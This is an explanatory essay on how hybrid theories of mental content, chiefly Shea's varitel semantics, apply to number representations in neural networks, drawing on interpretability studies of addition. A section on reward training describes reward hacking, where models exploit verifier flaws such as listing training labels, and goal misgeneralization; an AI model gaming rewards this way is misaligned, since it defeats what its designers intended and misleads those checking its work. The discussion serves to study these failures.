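# Structure, success and conflicting number content in neural networks: what hybrid theories of representation say

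## Two sources of content: mirroring a structure and succeeding at a task

A theory of content is a philosophical account of what makes an internal state of a mind or machine about one thing rather than another. Some theories base content on structure, where relations among internal states mirror relations in the world, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Others base it on what a creature or device achieves by acting on its internal states. Hybrid theories use both, and the most developed is varitel semantics, from Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018).

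The two sources of content usually agree. A map that mirrors the streets also helps people find the station. But suppose a neural network learns to add two-digit numbers from a faulty answer key that omits the carry from units to tens, and so lists 32 for 27 + 15. Given that problem, the trained network passes through an internal state that lines up with 42, then answers 32 and is rewarded. The state's place among the network's other number states suggests that it represents 42, but the reward suggests that it represents 32. If it represents 42, the network works out the right sum and later processing corrupts it, whereas if it represents 32, the network never works out the right sum at all.

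The case is invented, but networks do have states that line up with numbers. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models a language model's state for a number *a* as a point on a helix. One coordinate grows in proportion to *a*, and pairs of coordinates, cos(2π*a*/T) and sin(2π*a*/T), trace circles with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. A state lines up with 42 if it is at the point for 42 on the fitted helix. Since 42 and 32 differ by ten, they share the same point on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and only the linear coordinate and the circle with period 100 distinguish them.

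### Content, vehicle and error

A state's content is what it represents, and it determines what would make the state correct. Shea's example is the thought that each person at dinner needs 150 grams of pasta, which is correct if each person does need that much. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content, such as a pattern of firing neurons or of activation in a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers often conflate the two. The word "feature", for example, can mean a direction in a network's activation space or the thing it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In the addition case, the vehicle can be measured and only its content is in dispute.

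A state misrepresents when its correctness condition does not hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down the street and sees it as a cat. The paper is the target, *cat* is the content, and the two don't match. Many philosophers think that a state that could never misrepresent would not be a representation.

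If a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be wrong. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, describe a horse in poor light that sets off the state dogs normally set off. On this theory, the state's content must be something like *dog, or horse in poor light*, so the apparent mistake counts as correct. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. It also arises for numbers. If a glitch produces the 42-state on 27 + 16, the content becomes *42, or 43 when there is a glitch*, and the state again counts as correct.

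Errors also matter because we use content to explain behavior. Correct representation explains success, and misrepresentation explains failure. For example, a rat whose brain misrepresents its location sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. The faulty key is hard to fit into this pattern. If the network's state represents 42, the network represents the sum correctly but earns its reward by giving a different number.

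A complete description of a network's numerical operations predicts every output without mentioning what anything represents, and Shea grants that such a description always exists in principle. His test for a theory of content is whether talk of content explains a system's behaviour better than the causal description alone. A rifle fails this test, because saying that the moving firing pin represents that the trigger has been pressed adds nothing to the causal explanation of how the rifle fires. Shea also gives little weight to intuitions about what simple internal states represent, so the choice between 42 and 32 can't rest on which sounds right.

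### Structural correspondence

If the dot for one town on a map is nearer to a second dot than to a third, the same goes for the towns. Shea turns this into a general definition. Take some vehicles v₁, v₂, … with a relation V among them, and some things in the world with a relation H among them. A structural correspondence is a function f that assigns one of the things to each vehicle, leaves none of the things out, and satisfies, for every pair of vehicles,

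V(vᵢ, vⱼ) if and only if H(f(vᵢ), f(vⱼ)).

For a map, V might be the relation of lying within 5 centimetres of each other, and H the relation of lying within 5 kilometres of each other. For a number line, the vehicles are marks, V is the relation of being to the left of, H is the relation of being less than, and f maps each mark to the number that labels it. In general, f can map two vehicles to the same thing, but it cannot map one vehicle to more than one thing.

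The vehicles need not look like what they correspond to, so activation patterns can qualify just as ink marks do. The structure they form can depend on the task. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examines models that learn addition from scratch and finds that this structure depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into units. When the answer spans several units, the model must compute each one as a sum modulo 1000, and circular number structure emerges. When the answer is a single unit, several strategies work, and the structure varies with the optimizer, the procedure that updates the network's parameters.

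Structural correspondences are very easy to construct, even without looking inside the network. Suppose we match four activation patterns *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* to the numbers 1 to 4 in any order, say *a* to 3, *b* to 1, *c* to 4 and *d* to 2. We can then define a relation V that holds between exactly these ordered pairs: (*b*, *d*), (*b*, *a*), (*b*, *c*), (*d*, *a*), (*d*, *c*) and (*a*, *c*). V holds between two patterns exactly when the first one's number is less than the second's, so the patterns under V correspond structurally to the numbers under *less than*. The other 23 possible assignments also work, each with its own V. Shea makes the point with four macaques ranked by dominance, and any four ordered things would do. If correspondence alone fixed content, the four patterns would represent the numbers, the macaques and every other ordered set of four things at once.

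The obvious reply is that V is just a list of pairs, and that only natural relations should count. Shea thinks this restriction would rule out too much. It would also fail to settle the content in the addition case. *Greater by n* is clearly a natural relation, yet if one assignment of numbers to states preserves it, so does a second assignment that makes every number ten lower, and on that one the 42-state stands for 32. Requiring the correspondence to preserve addition rules out this shift, because (*x* − 10) + (*y* − 10) is not (*x* + *y*) − 10, but it still allows doubling every number.

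Accidental correspondences turn up in nature too. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes, and some relation among the three calls is bound to match how high off the ground each predator usually is, but there is no evidence that the monkeys get information about height from it. In machine learning, the problem grows with model size. Landau and Keren discuss the claim that large models come to share one representation of reality because the similarities among their internal states increasingly match. Follow-up work by Gröger and colleagues found that larger models also offer more opportunities for chance matches. Many of the reported similarities disappeared once they controlled for this, though some local agreement remained. So a number structure in a large network is weak evidence about content until someone shows that the network uses it. Shea adds this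 requirement by counting only an exploited correspondence, one that the system's processing relies on and that helps to explain its success.

### Success

Frank Ramsey gave the classic statement of the success idea in his half of Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). His example is a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with them. Ramsey suggested that the chicken believes the caterpillars are poisonous in the sense that its behaviour is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. The belief is true under the same condition that makes the behaviour useful.

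In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to every belief. In his formulation, quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), when a belief and a desire together cause an action, the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. The weak point is "guarantees", because someone who rightly believes that the cookies are in the cupboard may still fail to get them because of some other, false belief. Defenders answer that each belief feeds into many actions, so one can solve for its content as with simultaneous equations. But if the cupboard is locked, even someone with no false beliefs will fail to get the cookies. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing stands in their way. Nanay reasonably objects that people often act without any such belief, and that the theory becomes empty if this belief is defined as whatever would make success certain.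 He limits the theory to simple states that directly guide action, which is close to Ramsey's original scope.

If reward takes the place of a fulfilled desire, the success idea supports 32 as the content in the addition network. The network is rewarded for answering 32 if the key lists 32, regardless of what 27 + 15 equals.

Teleosemantics ties content to past success through the notion of function. A thing's function is roughly what it was selected to do, as the heart was selected to pump blood. Ruth Millikan's best-known example is the honeybee dance. Suppose two seconds of waggling sends other bees 400 metres towards the sun. This response helped earlier colonies survive because there was nectar at that spot, so the content of the dance is that there is nectar 400 metres away in that direction. If the same dance sends bees to an empty field today, it still has that content, but it is wrong.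 A theory of content must allow for such errors, and teleosemantics does so by basing content on past success.

Networks have no evolutionary history of that kind, but learning can also preserve what has worked. Fred Dretske built a theory of content on reward learning. An animal learns to reach to the right when a light comes on, because the light has meant a peanut on that side. In his theory, the new internal state gets its content from the fact that made the reaching succeed. Shea goes further by allowing several such processes, including learning from feedback, to give a system its task functions, which are the outcomes that count as success for it.

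Success at a task can also fail to determine a single content. If the answer key has no errors, the sum and the number listed in the key are the same on every training problem, so a record of which answers earned reward fits both descriptions equally well.

### Training by reward and how it goes wrong

Many current reasoning models learn partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces several answers to a problem, and a verifier, often a program with an answer key, gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the better-rewarded answers more probable. In the standard method that Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, an answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers 27 + 15 eight times under the faulty key, twice with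 32 and six times with 42. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Because the scores depend on the rewards and not on the true sum, each 32 scores roughly +1.7 and each 42 roughly −0.6.

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the checking, without doing what the designers intended. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes it as a rise in the trained reward while the true objective falls. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) define a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. They show that the training objective depends only on the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, not on whether the answer is correct. They also describe models that had to infer a general rule from labelled examples but instead listed the label of each example. The verifier accepted the lists because it checked only the labels.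 Gupta and Joshi report a maths checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more. The key that lists 32 is worse than the verifiers in Moya and colleagues' analysis, because those accept some wrong answers but never reject a right one.

A network misgeneralizes when it learns a rule that fits every training case but departs from the intended rule on new ones. This can happen even when the checking is flawless. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from faulty specification, because the learned program competently pursues the wrong goal even though the designers specified the right one. In a well-known example, retold in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an agent learns to collect a coin that always sits at the end of a game level. When the designers move the coin, the agent ignores it and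 runs to the end. Similarly, if no training problem needs a carry, a network that adds the columns separately will match a perfect answer key in training but answer 32 to 27 + 15.

### Representation without belief

Shea restricts his theory to states he calls subpersonal. Their content doesn't depend on consciousness, on justifying anything to a person, on giving reasons to other people, or on a structure like that of sentences. He sets aside ordinary beliefs and desires, which have some or all of these features, as harder cases. Ramsey drew a similar line when he moved from the chicken to beliefs that people express in words. Shea's range includes computers and control devices, so his theory can apply to a state inside an addition network.

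The state in the addition network could represent 42 even if the network believes nothing about 27 + 15. Williams and colleagues call it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs, and philosophers who look for beliefs in language models require more than a state that carries information.

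## How an internal number structure acquires content on Shea's theory

Structural correspondences are everywhere, so Shea needs a way to pick out the few that matter for content. On his theory, a correspondence is exploitable if the system is in a position to use it. It fixes content only if the system does use it, in a way that helps to explain the system's success. Shea contrasts a useless correspondence with a useful one. Under some mapping, the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London match India's towns, mountains and rivers, but nobody can use this match. The Survey of India was an achievement because it produced maps on which visible distances matched distances on the ground that the colonial government cared about.

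### Exploitable correspondences

Take a correspondence between a relation V among vehicles and a relation H among things in the world. For Shea it is exploitable by a system if:

- processing in the system is systematically sensitive to V, and
- H and the things it relates are of significance to the system.

Sensitivity is causal, so whether V holds between two vehicles must affect what happens next in the system. "Systematically" means that V has the same kind of effect whichever vehicles it relates, and that if V comes in degrees, its effect varies with the degree. Some mapping will match the colour differences between brain cells to something in the world, but the match is not exploitable because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of its cells.

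V must also exist independently of how later processing treats the vehicles. Otherwise a look-up table, which stores a separate response for every symbol, would qualify, because we can always define a relation among the symbols by comparing their responses. Arbitrary correspondences would then count again. In the addition network, V therefore has to be something like a distance or an angle between the activation patterns themselves, not the order that the network's answers put its internal states in.

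Significance depends on the system's task functions. Shea therefore restricts V by how the system processes its vehicles and H by what the system has to achieve, instead of requiring the relations to be natural.

### Place cells and unmediated explanation

Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that each fire when the rat is in one particular part of its surroundings. One cell might fire in the top right corner of an enclosure and another halfway down the left side. These responses alone don't give the rat a map, because it could learn to press a lever whenever the top-right cell fires without relating that cell to any other. The cells also aren't arranged in the brain the way the places are arranged in the enclosure.

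Co-activation makes the difference. Cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other, probably because they fired one after another when the rat explored. When the rat rests, its place cells fire in sequences that no longer depend on where it is. Some sequences retrace routes it has taken, and others follow the route it is about to take towards a place where it expects food.

Shea supposes that the rat plans its route by running through several of these sequences that lead to the food and following the shortest. He grants that this is a simplification, since the real search probably runs across all the cells in parallel. Both conditions hold on this account, because co-activation affects which route the rat takes, and distances between places matter to an animal whose task functions include getting to food.

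The correspondence is therefore exploitable. To fix content, it must also play an unmediated role in explaining how the rat performs its task functions. The quickest sequence of cells corresponds to the shortest route, so the rat reaches the food efficiently from many starting points. The food then reinforces the behaviour. Since the correspondence between co-activation and distance is part of this explanation, Shea concludes that the co-activation of two place cells represents that the corresponding places are close together. He calls such a correspondence an unmediated explanatory (UE) structural correspondence.

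"Unmediated" excludes a correspondence that explains success only by way of another. Shea imagines a case in which co-activation matches differences in light intensity between places even better than it matches distances. We could then explain the rat's success by citing the light, but only because light happens to vary with location. The rat gets to its food by covering the right ground, so co-activation would still represent distance.

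In the addition network, too, the number states could correspond to either of two sets of numbers, the true sums or those in the faulty key. These differ by ten on every problem with a carry from units to tens. To apply Shea's condition, we have to decide which correspondence directly explains the network's success.

### Structures that go unused

A vervet monkey that hears the eagle alarm call responds to that call alone and doesn't compare it with the leopard call. Its processing is therefore not sensitive to the relation between calls that matches the predators' heights off the ground. The calls fail at this first step, so the relation represents nothing. Each call still has content, because it correlates with a kind of predator and the monkeys act on that correlation.

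The honeybee dance is a harder case because its structure is not contrived. Different dances indicate different directions, and the relations among the dances mirror the relations among the directions. Shea argues that the bees don't exploit this correspondence either. A bee that watches a dance responds only to that dance when she flies off. If she never relates one dance to another, the relation between them doesn't guide her behaviour.

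The regularity of the dances is still useful, because one rule covers a very large number of them, including dances no bee has performed before, and a slightly inaccurate dance still sends bees in roughly the right direction. Shea follows Peter Godfrey-Smith in calling such a sign system organized. In a structural representation, by contrast, several vehicles together guide a single piece of behaviour.

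The difference may not show in behaviour. Shea adapts an example from Robert Cummins, a toy car steered by a pin that runs along a slot in a card. The bends in the slot match those in a track. As the wheels turn, they move the pin along the card by a matching amount, so the car keeps its place by using distances on the card to stand in for distances on the track. If sensors instead constantly detected the car's location and set the pin accordingly, the card would be the same and the car would drive the same way, but it would no longer exploit the correspondence between the two sets of distances.

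An orderly arrangement of number states is therefore not enough to give the structure content. If later layers read only one number state at a time, the network would be like the bees. Addition looks more promising because it combines two numbers in one episode.

### Count words and new vehicles

Shea's own number example is a child learning to count. At first the words "one", "two" and "three" are sounds with no relation among them that the child can use. Once the child knows the list by heart, each word tends to bring the next one to mind. This relation among the words corresponds to the successor relation between each number and the next. The child could now work out that seven is more than five by running through the list. Rote learning adds a relation among the vehicles, which makes the correspondence exploitable. The correspondence fixes content once the child uses it to perform a task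 function.

Training shapes a network's number states together with the layers that read them. Shea allows that feedback can create the correspondence at the same time as it reinforces a behaviour, and he mentions neural network models as a possible case.

On Shea's theory, a vehicle that joins a structure late can get its content from its relations to the vehicles already there, and this is the feature of the theory that matters most for conflicts between structure and reward. Suppose a new place cell becomes part of the co-activation network but never responds to the rat's actual location. It correlates with no place, and no reward has ever depended on it. Shea holds that it would still represent the place that fits its co-activation relations to the other cells, just as an unlabelled dot on a map picks out a spot by its distances from everything else on the map. Co-activation has the same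 significance for every cell it relates, so a new cell gets content as soon as it enters into the relation.

Suppose an addition network has never been given a problem whose answer is 42. On its first such problem, it forms a state that lies at the point for 42, between the states for 41 and 43. If the network already exploits the structure, the new state represents 42 before any answer based on it has earned or lost a reward. The faulty key may then reward the answer 32, but that reward conflicts with the content the state already has. If content came only from each state's own record of correlation and reward, the new state would start with no content for the reward to conflict with.

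A dance that no bee has performed before also has content, without any structural representation, but it gets that content differently from the silent place cell. The new dance falls under a general correlation between dances and nectar, so its direction still carries information about where the nectar is. The silent cell carries no such information about its place. It can represent that place only because its neighbours represent theirs, which they do because they correlate with them.

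Shea thinks an exploited correspondence could even arise by chance. Groups of neurons can fall into repeating cycles of activity, and a ten-step cycle corresponds to the ten main stages of some plant's life. If an animal's brain came to use the timing of the cycle to work out the timing of the plant's growth, the correspondence would fix content even though the cycle had previously carried no information about plants.

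### Two questions to ask of a language model

In a language model the vehicles are whole patterns of activation. Shea discusses a similar case in the human brain, where the distances between patterns of neural activity can match the similarities among the objects a person sees. He warns that such a match doesn't by itself show that the brain computes with those distances. But he thinks people probably do rely on them when they judge which objects are alike, because the distances particular to one person's brain predict that person's own judgements.

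Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the theory to language models by splitting the issue of exploitation into two questions. The causal sensitivity question is whether relations among internal states affect later processing. The success relevance question is whether the model's success depends on how closely those relations correspond to a particular structure outside the model. The first matches Shea's sensitivity condition, and the second covers both significance and explanatory role.

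Researchers who find that a language model's internal states correspond to something often conclude that the model represents that thing. Williams points out that the match may instead be a coincidence or a by-product of a match with something else. For example, the states that colour words produce in some models partly mirror the similarities among the colours. But people also use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model may be exploiting only a correspondence with patterns of word use. Shea's word "unmediated" is meant to deal with this problem.

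The same problem arises for numbers. *Convergent Evolution* reports periodic structure, with periods 2, 5 and 10, in the number states of every language model it examined. The same periods also appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text. To test whether the structure reflects more than these frequencies, the researchers trained a linear classifier to recover a number's last digit from its state. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the classifier scored 85 for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It scored at chance for an LSTM, an older type of network trained on the same text, although the LSTM's signal at period 10 was stronger. The LSTM's states for numbers ending in 3, for example, have a distinctive average, but they are so spread out that they overlap with the states for numbers with other last digits.

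In another version of the experiment, the researchers replaced every number in the transformer's training text with one drawn at random, keeping the overall frequency of each number the same. The periodic signal remained, but the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. So a periodic signal may reflect only how often people write each number.

A high classifier score is better evidence, but it doesn't establish that Shea's sensitivity condition is met. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish information that is useful for a system's goals, information in a format that the system could easily use, and information that it actually uses. The classifier shows that the last digit is available in a usable format, but not that later layers use it.

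To test causal sensitivity, researchers have to change the internal states and see what happens to the output. Williams's example is a study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick of how language models name capital cities. They found that certain layers add a particular vector to the state for "Poland", after which the model answers "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to the state for "China", the model answered "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so Williams treats the result only as a hint. It is still the right kind of evidence because it concerns a relation between states, whereas showing that a single state affects the output would not be enough.

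Testing success relevance requires a different intervention. Williams proposes adjusting the internal structure to match one candidate more closely, then doing the same for a rival, and seeing which change improves performance more. For capitals, one candidate is the real pairing of countries with their capitals. Another pairs each country with the city that texts mention most often alongside it, which for Australia is probably Sydney.

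Chen and colleagues did something close to this in 2023. They pushed a model's state for a city away from the city's true coordinates, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the state towards the true coordinates helped slightly. Williams has reservations because Chen and colleagues tested no rival structure and scored answers by real geography, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams thinks that what counts as success for a model depends on how it was trained.

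### The number helix

The best-known evidence on addition comes from *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark. They gave three language models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. They then fitted a helix to the models' number states and asked whether the models use the helix.

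Kantamneni and Tegmark's main method was activation patching, which transplants an internal state from one run of a model into another. Suppose we run GPT-J on 27 + 15 and record its state for 27. We then run it on 60 + 15, replace its state for 60 with the recorded state, and measure how much the model's score for the answer 42 rises. They also patched in an artificial state, the point for 27 on the fitted helix. If the helix captures what the model uses, the artificial state should work almost as well as the recorded one.

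At the most effective layer, the helix point raised GPT-J's score for the right answer by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 for the recorded state, 6.13 for a standard statistical compression of that state, and 3.09 for a polynomial curve. Deleting the helix directions from the state did about as much damage as deleting the whole state.

They also fitted a helix to the numbers in a random order, and patching with it had no effect. This control addresses the worry that correspondences are too easy to find. The shuffled assignment also preserves *less than* under some artificial relation, but the model is not sensitive to that relation.

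Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the state at the end of an addition problem fits the answer's point on the helix. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mostly build this state, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They propose that the model adds as if turning the hand of a clock. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 27 lies at 97.2 degrees and 15 at 54 degrees. These angles add up to 151.2 degrees, the position of 42.

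If the model adds angles, it relates two number states to each other in a single episode, which bees never do with their dances, and it treats every pair the same way. That would be a clear case of systematic sensitivity. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. Nikankin and colleagues had argued that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. A large enough collection of narrow rules begins to resemble a look-up table. Kantamneni and Tegmark's study therefore gives strong evidence that a state's position on the helix affects the answer, but weaker evidence that the model processes positions systematically.

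In a check that bears on new vehicles, they fitted a circle with period 100 using only numbers that don't end in 3, then located the states for 3, 13 and so on up to 93. Each landed roughly where it should, with 93 between 89 and 95. In a similar check, a helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked when they patched in the other 20%. A state's place in the structure therefore predicts which number it goes with, even for numbers left out of the fit. However, all of these numbers were very likely in the model's training data. To test Shea's claim about new vehicles, one would have to keep a number out of training.

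GPT-J's mistakes closely resemble the running example. When it gives a wrong number, the number is exactly ten too low 45.7% of the time and exactly ten too high 27.9% of the time. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's results, the answers that were ten too low did not occur mainly when the units digits added up to ten or more, as they should if GPT-J were forgetting to carry. They concluded that the fault probably lies in the readout, the late layers that turn the helix state into an answer. If so, GPT-J sometimes forms the state for 42 and then answers 32, although no one has rewarded it for doing so. The inference is indirect, because they ruled out a forgotten carry but did not inspect the state behind each wrong answer.

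### A circle that the sum bypasses

Later work on one of the same models shows that a model can have a clear structure in its states but compute with a different one. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model's states for the months form a circle, but it answers by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and later converting 14 into February, rather than by moving six steps around the circle. The addition happens at layer 18 and uses periods that suit ordinary decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10, with no sign of the period 12 that suits months.

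Feucht and colleagues showed this with several interventions. When they patched the relevant part of the state from 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched from the August question into an addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across such cases it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month.

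They also steered the model by moving its state to the position for a different sum. For the question about four months after March, changing the internal sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June, and across the tasks the answers shifted as predicted. They took the steering directions only from ordinary addition problems. However, they had to amplify the signal tenfold, which suggests these directions alone may not fully control later processing.

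Finally, they traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the relevant part of layer 18. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each period, and the outputs of each group add up to an arrow that points to the sum's position on that group's circle.

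This is better evidence of systematic sensitivity than the helix study provides. It partly fills the gap in the account of how a model combines two numbers, and it shows the same few neurons handling months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, which we would not expect if the model used a separate rule for each case. The study covers only one model, though, and the researchers say the mechanism may not carry over to others.

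The circle of months, by contrast, seems to play no part in the addition. At the position in the text where the model computes the sum, Feucht and colleagues could not reliably detect the circle until layers 22 to 25, after the sum had formed. The circle exists, but the model does not seem to use it for this step, just as bees do not use the relations among their dances. The model may still use the circle elsewhere, perhaps to turn 14 back into February, which Feucht and colleagues did not study.

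They also found correct sums in the model's internal states when its answers were wrong. The model gives the wrong month when asked what comes twenty months after October. But when the researchers patched its state from that question into an addition problem, it often answered 30, the correct sum. Across the months questions the model had answered wrongly, this patching produced the correct sum 63% of the time. This supports the idea of a correct intermediate state followed by a faulty readout more directly than GPT-J's errors do, because here the researchers intervened on the states themselves.

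Researchers can also test a structure by keeping it and discarding everything else. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies both tests to models trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. In one test, the researchers kept only the average activation and five periodic components. In the other, they removed those five components and kept the rest to see whether performance would collapse. They concluded that the models rely on the periodic structure. The two tests show whether a structure is sufficient and whether it is necessary for the task, but not what it represents.

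None of these studies settles success relevance. Damaging the structure makes the models less accurate, so it contributes to right answers. But the language models learned from ordinary text, where the number that usually follows "27 + 15 =" is also the true sum. A correspondence with the true sums would explain the models' success as well as a correspondence with what people usually write, and no one has run Williams's comparison between the two. That comparison requires a model for which the true answer and the successful answer differ, as they do under the faulty key, and an account of what makes an answer successful for that model.

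## How rewards decide what counts as success

Shea sets two conditions for a task function, the kind of outcome that counts as success for a system. The system must produce the outcome robustly, and either some process must have stabilized the outcome or someone must have designed the system to produce it.

### Robust and stabilized outcomes

A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and under different external conditions that could affect its success. A squirrel heading for the nuts in a bird feeder meets this standard, because if it falls off its branch it sets out again from the ground. A constantly shaking ball would end up at the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't do so robustly, because it doesn't respond to any input. The inputs must also differ in kind. A mechanism that switches on at both 19.5°C and 20°C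 has only one kind of input, whereas one that responds to warmth and to light has two.

It is less clear how this applies to an addition network. Twenty-three problems with two-digit numbers, from 10 + 32 to 32 + 10, have the answer 42, so a network that gets them all right reaches one answer from many inputs. But these inputs may be more like neighbouring temperatures than like warmth and light, and few external conditions can interfere with a written sum. Shea treats robustness as a matter of degree and expects content to explain less when there is less robustness. Ruth Millikan's definition of function does not require robustness, and some of Shea's critics doubt that he needs to require it.

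An outcome is stabilized if its past consequences help explain why the system is now disposed to produce it. The philosopher Larry Wright used this idea to define functions in general, but his definition covers too much. If a hose leaks gas that poisons everyone who comes close enough to fix it, the leak continues because of its own effects, so by Wright's definition leaking is the hose's function. Shea therefore accepts only three stabilizing processes: natural selection, learning, and contribution to an organism's survival.

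The bacterium *E. coli* illustrates survival. It swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. This often takes it out of danger, so both the bacterium and its habit of tumbling persist. A child who learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile illustrates learning. In each case the contribution must be systematic, so a single lucky accident doesn't create a function, and it must also be direct. When a macaque reaches for a grape, the stabilized function is getting the grape, because moving the arm helps only as a means of getting it.

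An artificial network is not an organism and has no biological ancestors, so its task functions would have to come from learning or design. Shea accepts that training can give a network task functions. He discusses ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into two categories. Training replaces the connection strengths that lead to sorting errors and preserves those that lead to correct sorting, so putting each object in the correct box becomes a task function. A verifier's rewards work similarly when they make the better-rewarded answers more probable.

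The reward need not do the system any good. A rat can learn to press a lever that electrically stimulates the reward centres of its brain. This doesn't help it survive or reproduce, but Shea says the rat acquires a new task function. He adds that we can explain a habit by the rewards that shaped it without explaining why those rewards have any effect. A faulty verifier can therefore give a network a task function even if the answers it rewards are no use to anyone.

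### Why Shea requires history

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and creating an exact copy of a human being. Landau and Keren explain that this "Swampman" is a problem for theories that base content on evolution, because it works just as a person does but has no evolutionary past.

Shea uses simpler cases. Suppose an earthquake in an engineer's workshop happens to assemble a machine that runs along the bench and always stops at a point T. A chance event then alters one of its parts, and from then on it always stops somewhere else. We can't tell from the machine itself whether it has gone wrong or just has a new stopping point. But suppose there is a power source at T, and the machine had recharged there several times before the change. Reaching T then helps to explain why the machine is still running, so stopping elsewhere is a failure.

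He makes the same point with two swamp systems, Catcher and Misser, that reach for moving objects. Catcher catches them, but Misser reaches slightly too wide, so they glance off its hand. If success were just whatever a system robustly does, both would be succeeding, and an occasional catch would be a mistake for Misser. A small internal change could also turn Catcher into Misser, and we would have to say it was now succeeding at something else.

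Shea accepts that his theory implies a swamp system has no content when it first appears. He thinks this is tolerable because the system begins to acquire task functions as soon as the consequences of its behaviour shape it. Landau and Keren think this supports attributing content to artificial systems, which can learn without having evolved.

Shea calls his view a "very modern history" theory, because even very recent learning can establish a function. He objects to avoiding history by defining success as whatever would benefit the system in future. Almost any behaviour would be beneficial in some circumstances, so this definition would create far too many functions. A future benefit also can't explain why a system behaves as it does now, whereas past benefits can.

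It follows that two addition networks could have the same weights but differ in whether 32 is a successful answer to 27 + 15. Suppose one network learned to answer 32 from the answer key that drops carries. The other learned to add correctly, but a hardware fault then happened to give it the same weights as the first. When they answer 32, the first network is doing what feedback trained it to do, while the second is malfunctioning.

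### Predicting text and satisfying raters

Williams uses Shea's account to work out what language models succeed at. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, in existing text. Each adjustment to the model depends on how its prediction differs from the token that came next. This procedure does not penalize the most likely continuation for being false. Williams concludes that pretraining stabilizes the production of probable text.

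Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores serve as the reward. Williams argues that if the raters are told to prefer honest and helpful answers, the truth of an answer is part of what causes the reward, so giving true answers can become one of the model's tasks.

To illustrate the difference, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears the news at first and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that nobody has retrained still answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital. It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict what people write.

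The example separates the fact from the text by changing the fact. We can't do the same with addition, because 27 + 15 could not have had a different sum. We can only change what people write or what the key lists.

We can't tell what a model's internal states represent from its task alone. Williams imagines a pretrained model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. When naming a capital, the model might first represent the correct one and then shift to a likely mistake. A network could similarly represent 42 before answering 32.

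Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach a similar conclusion by distinguishing proximate from ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are the broader things it achieves by doing so, which can include stating facts about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback gives a model this last function when raters reward truthfulness. If the model then says something false, it has failed at one of its functions, even if it does so often.

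Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that pretraining alone may be enough in narrow domains such as games. Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, learned to predict legal moves. They argue that the most efficient way to predict such a list is to learn the rules, so that predicting legal moves becomes a function in its own right. Arithmetic resembles a game in that its rules determine the answer.

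This goes further than Williams's argument supports. A rule can be an efficient way to earn a reward without being what the reward stabilizes. If the game records had regularly contained a particular illegal move, training would have favoured predicting that move too. The same would be true of a common mistake in written sums.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that worked examples in a prompt can set a temporary standard of success, even though the examples leave the model's weights unchanged. On that view, a few examples that omit the carry might make 32 the successful answer for one conversation. It is doubtful whether Shea's definition covers this, because the examples do not result from anything the model did earlier.

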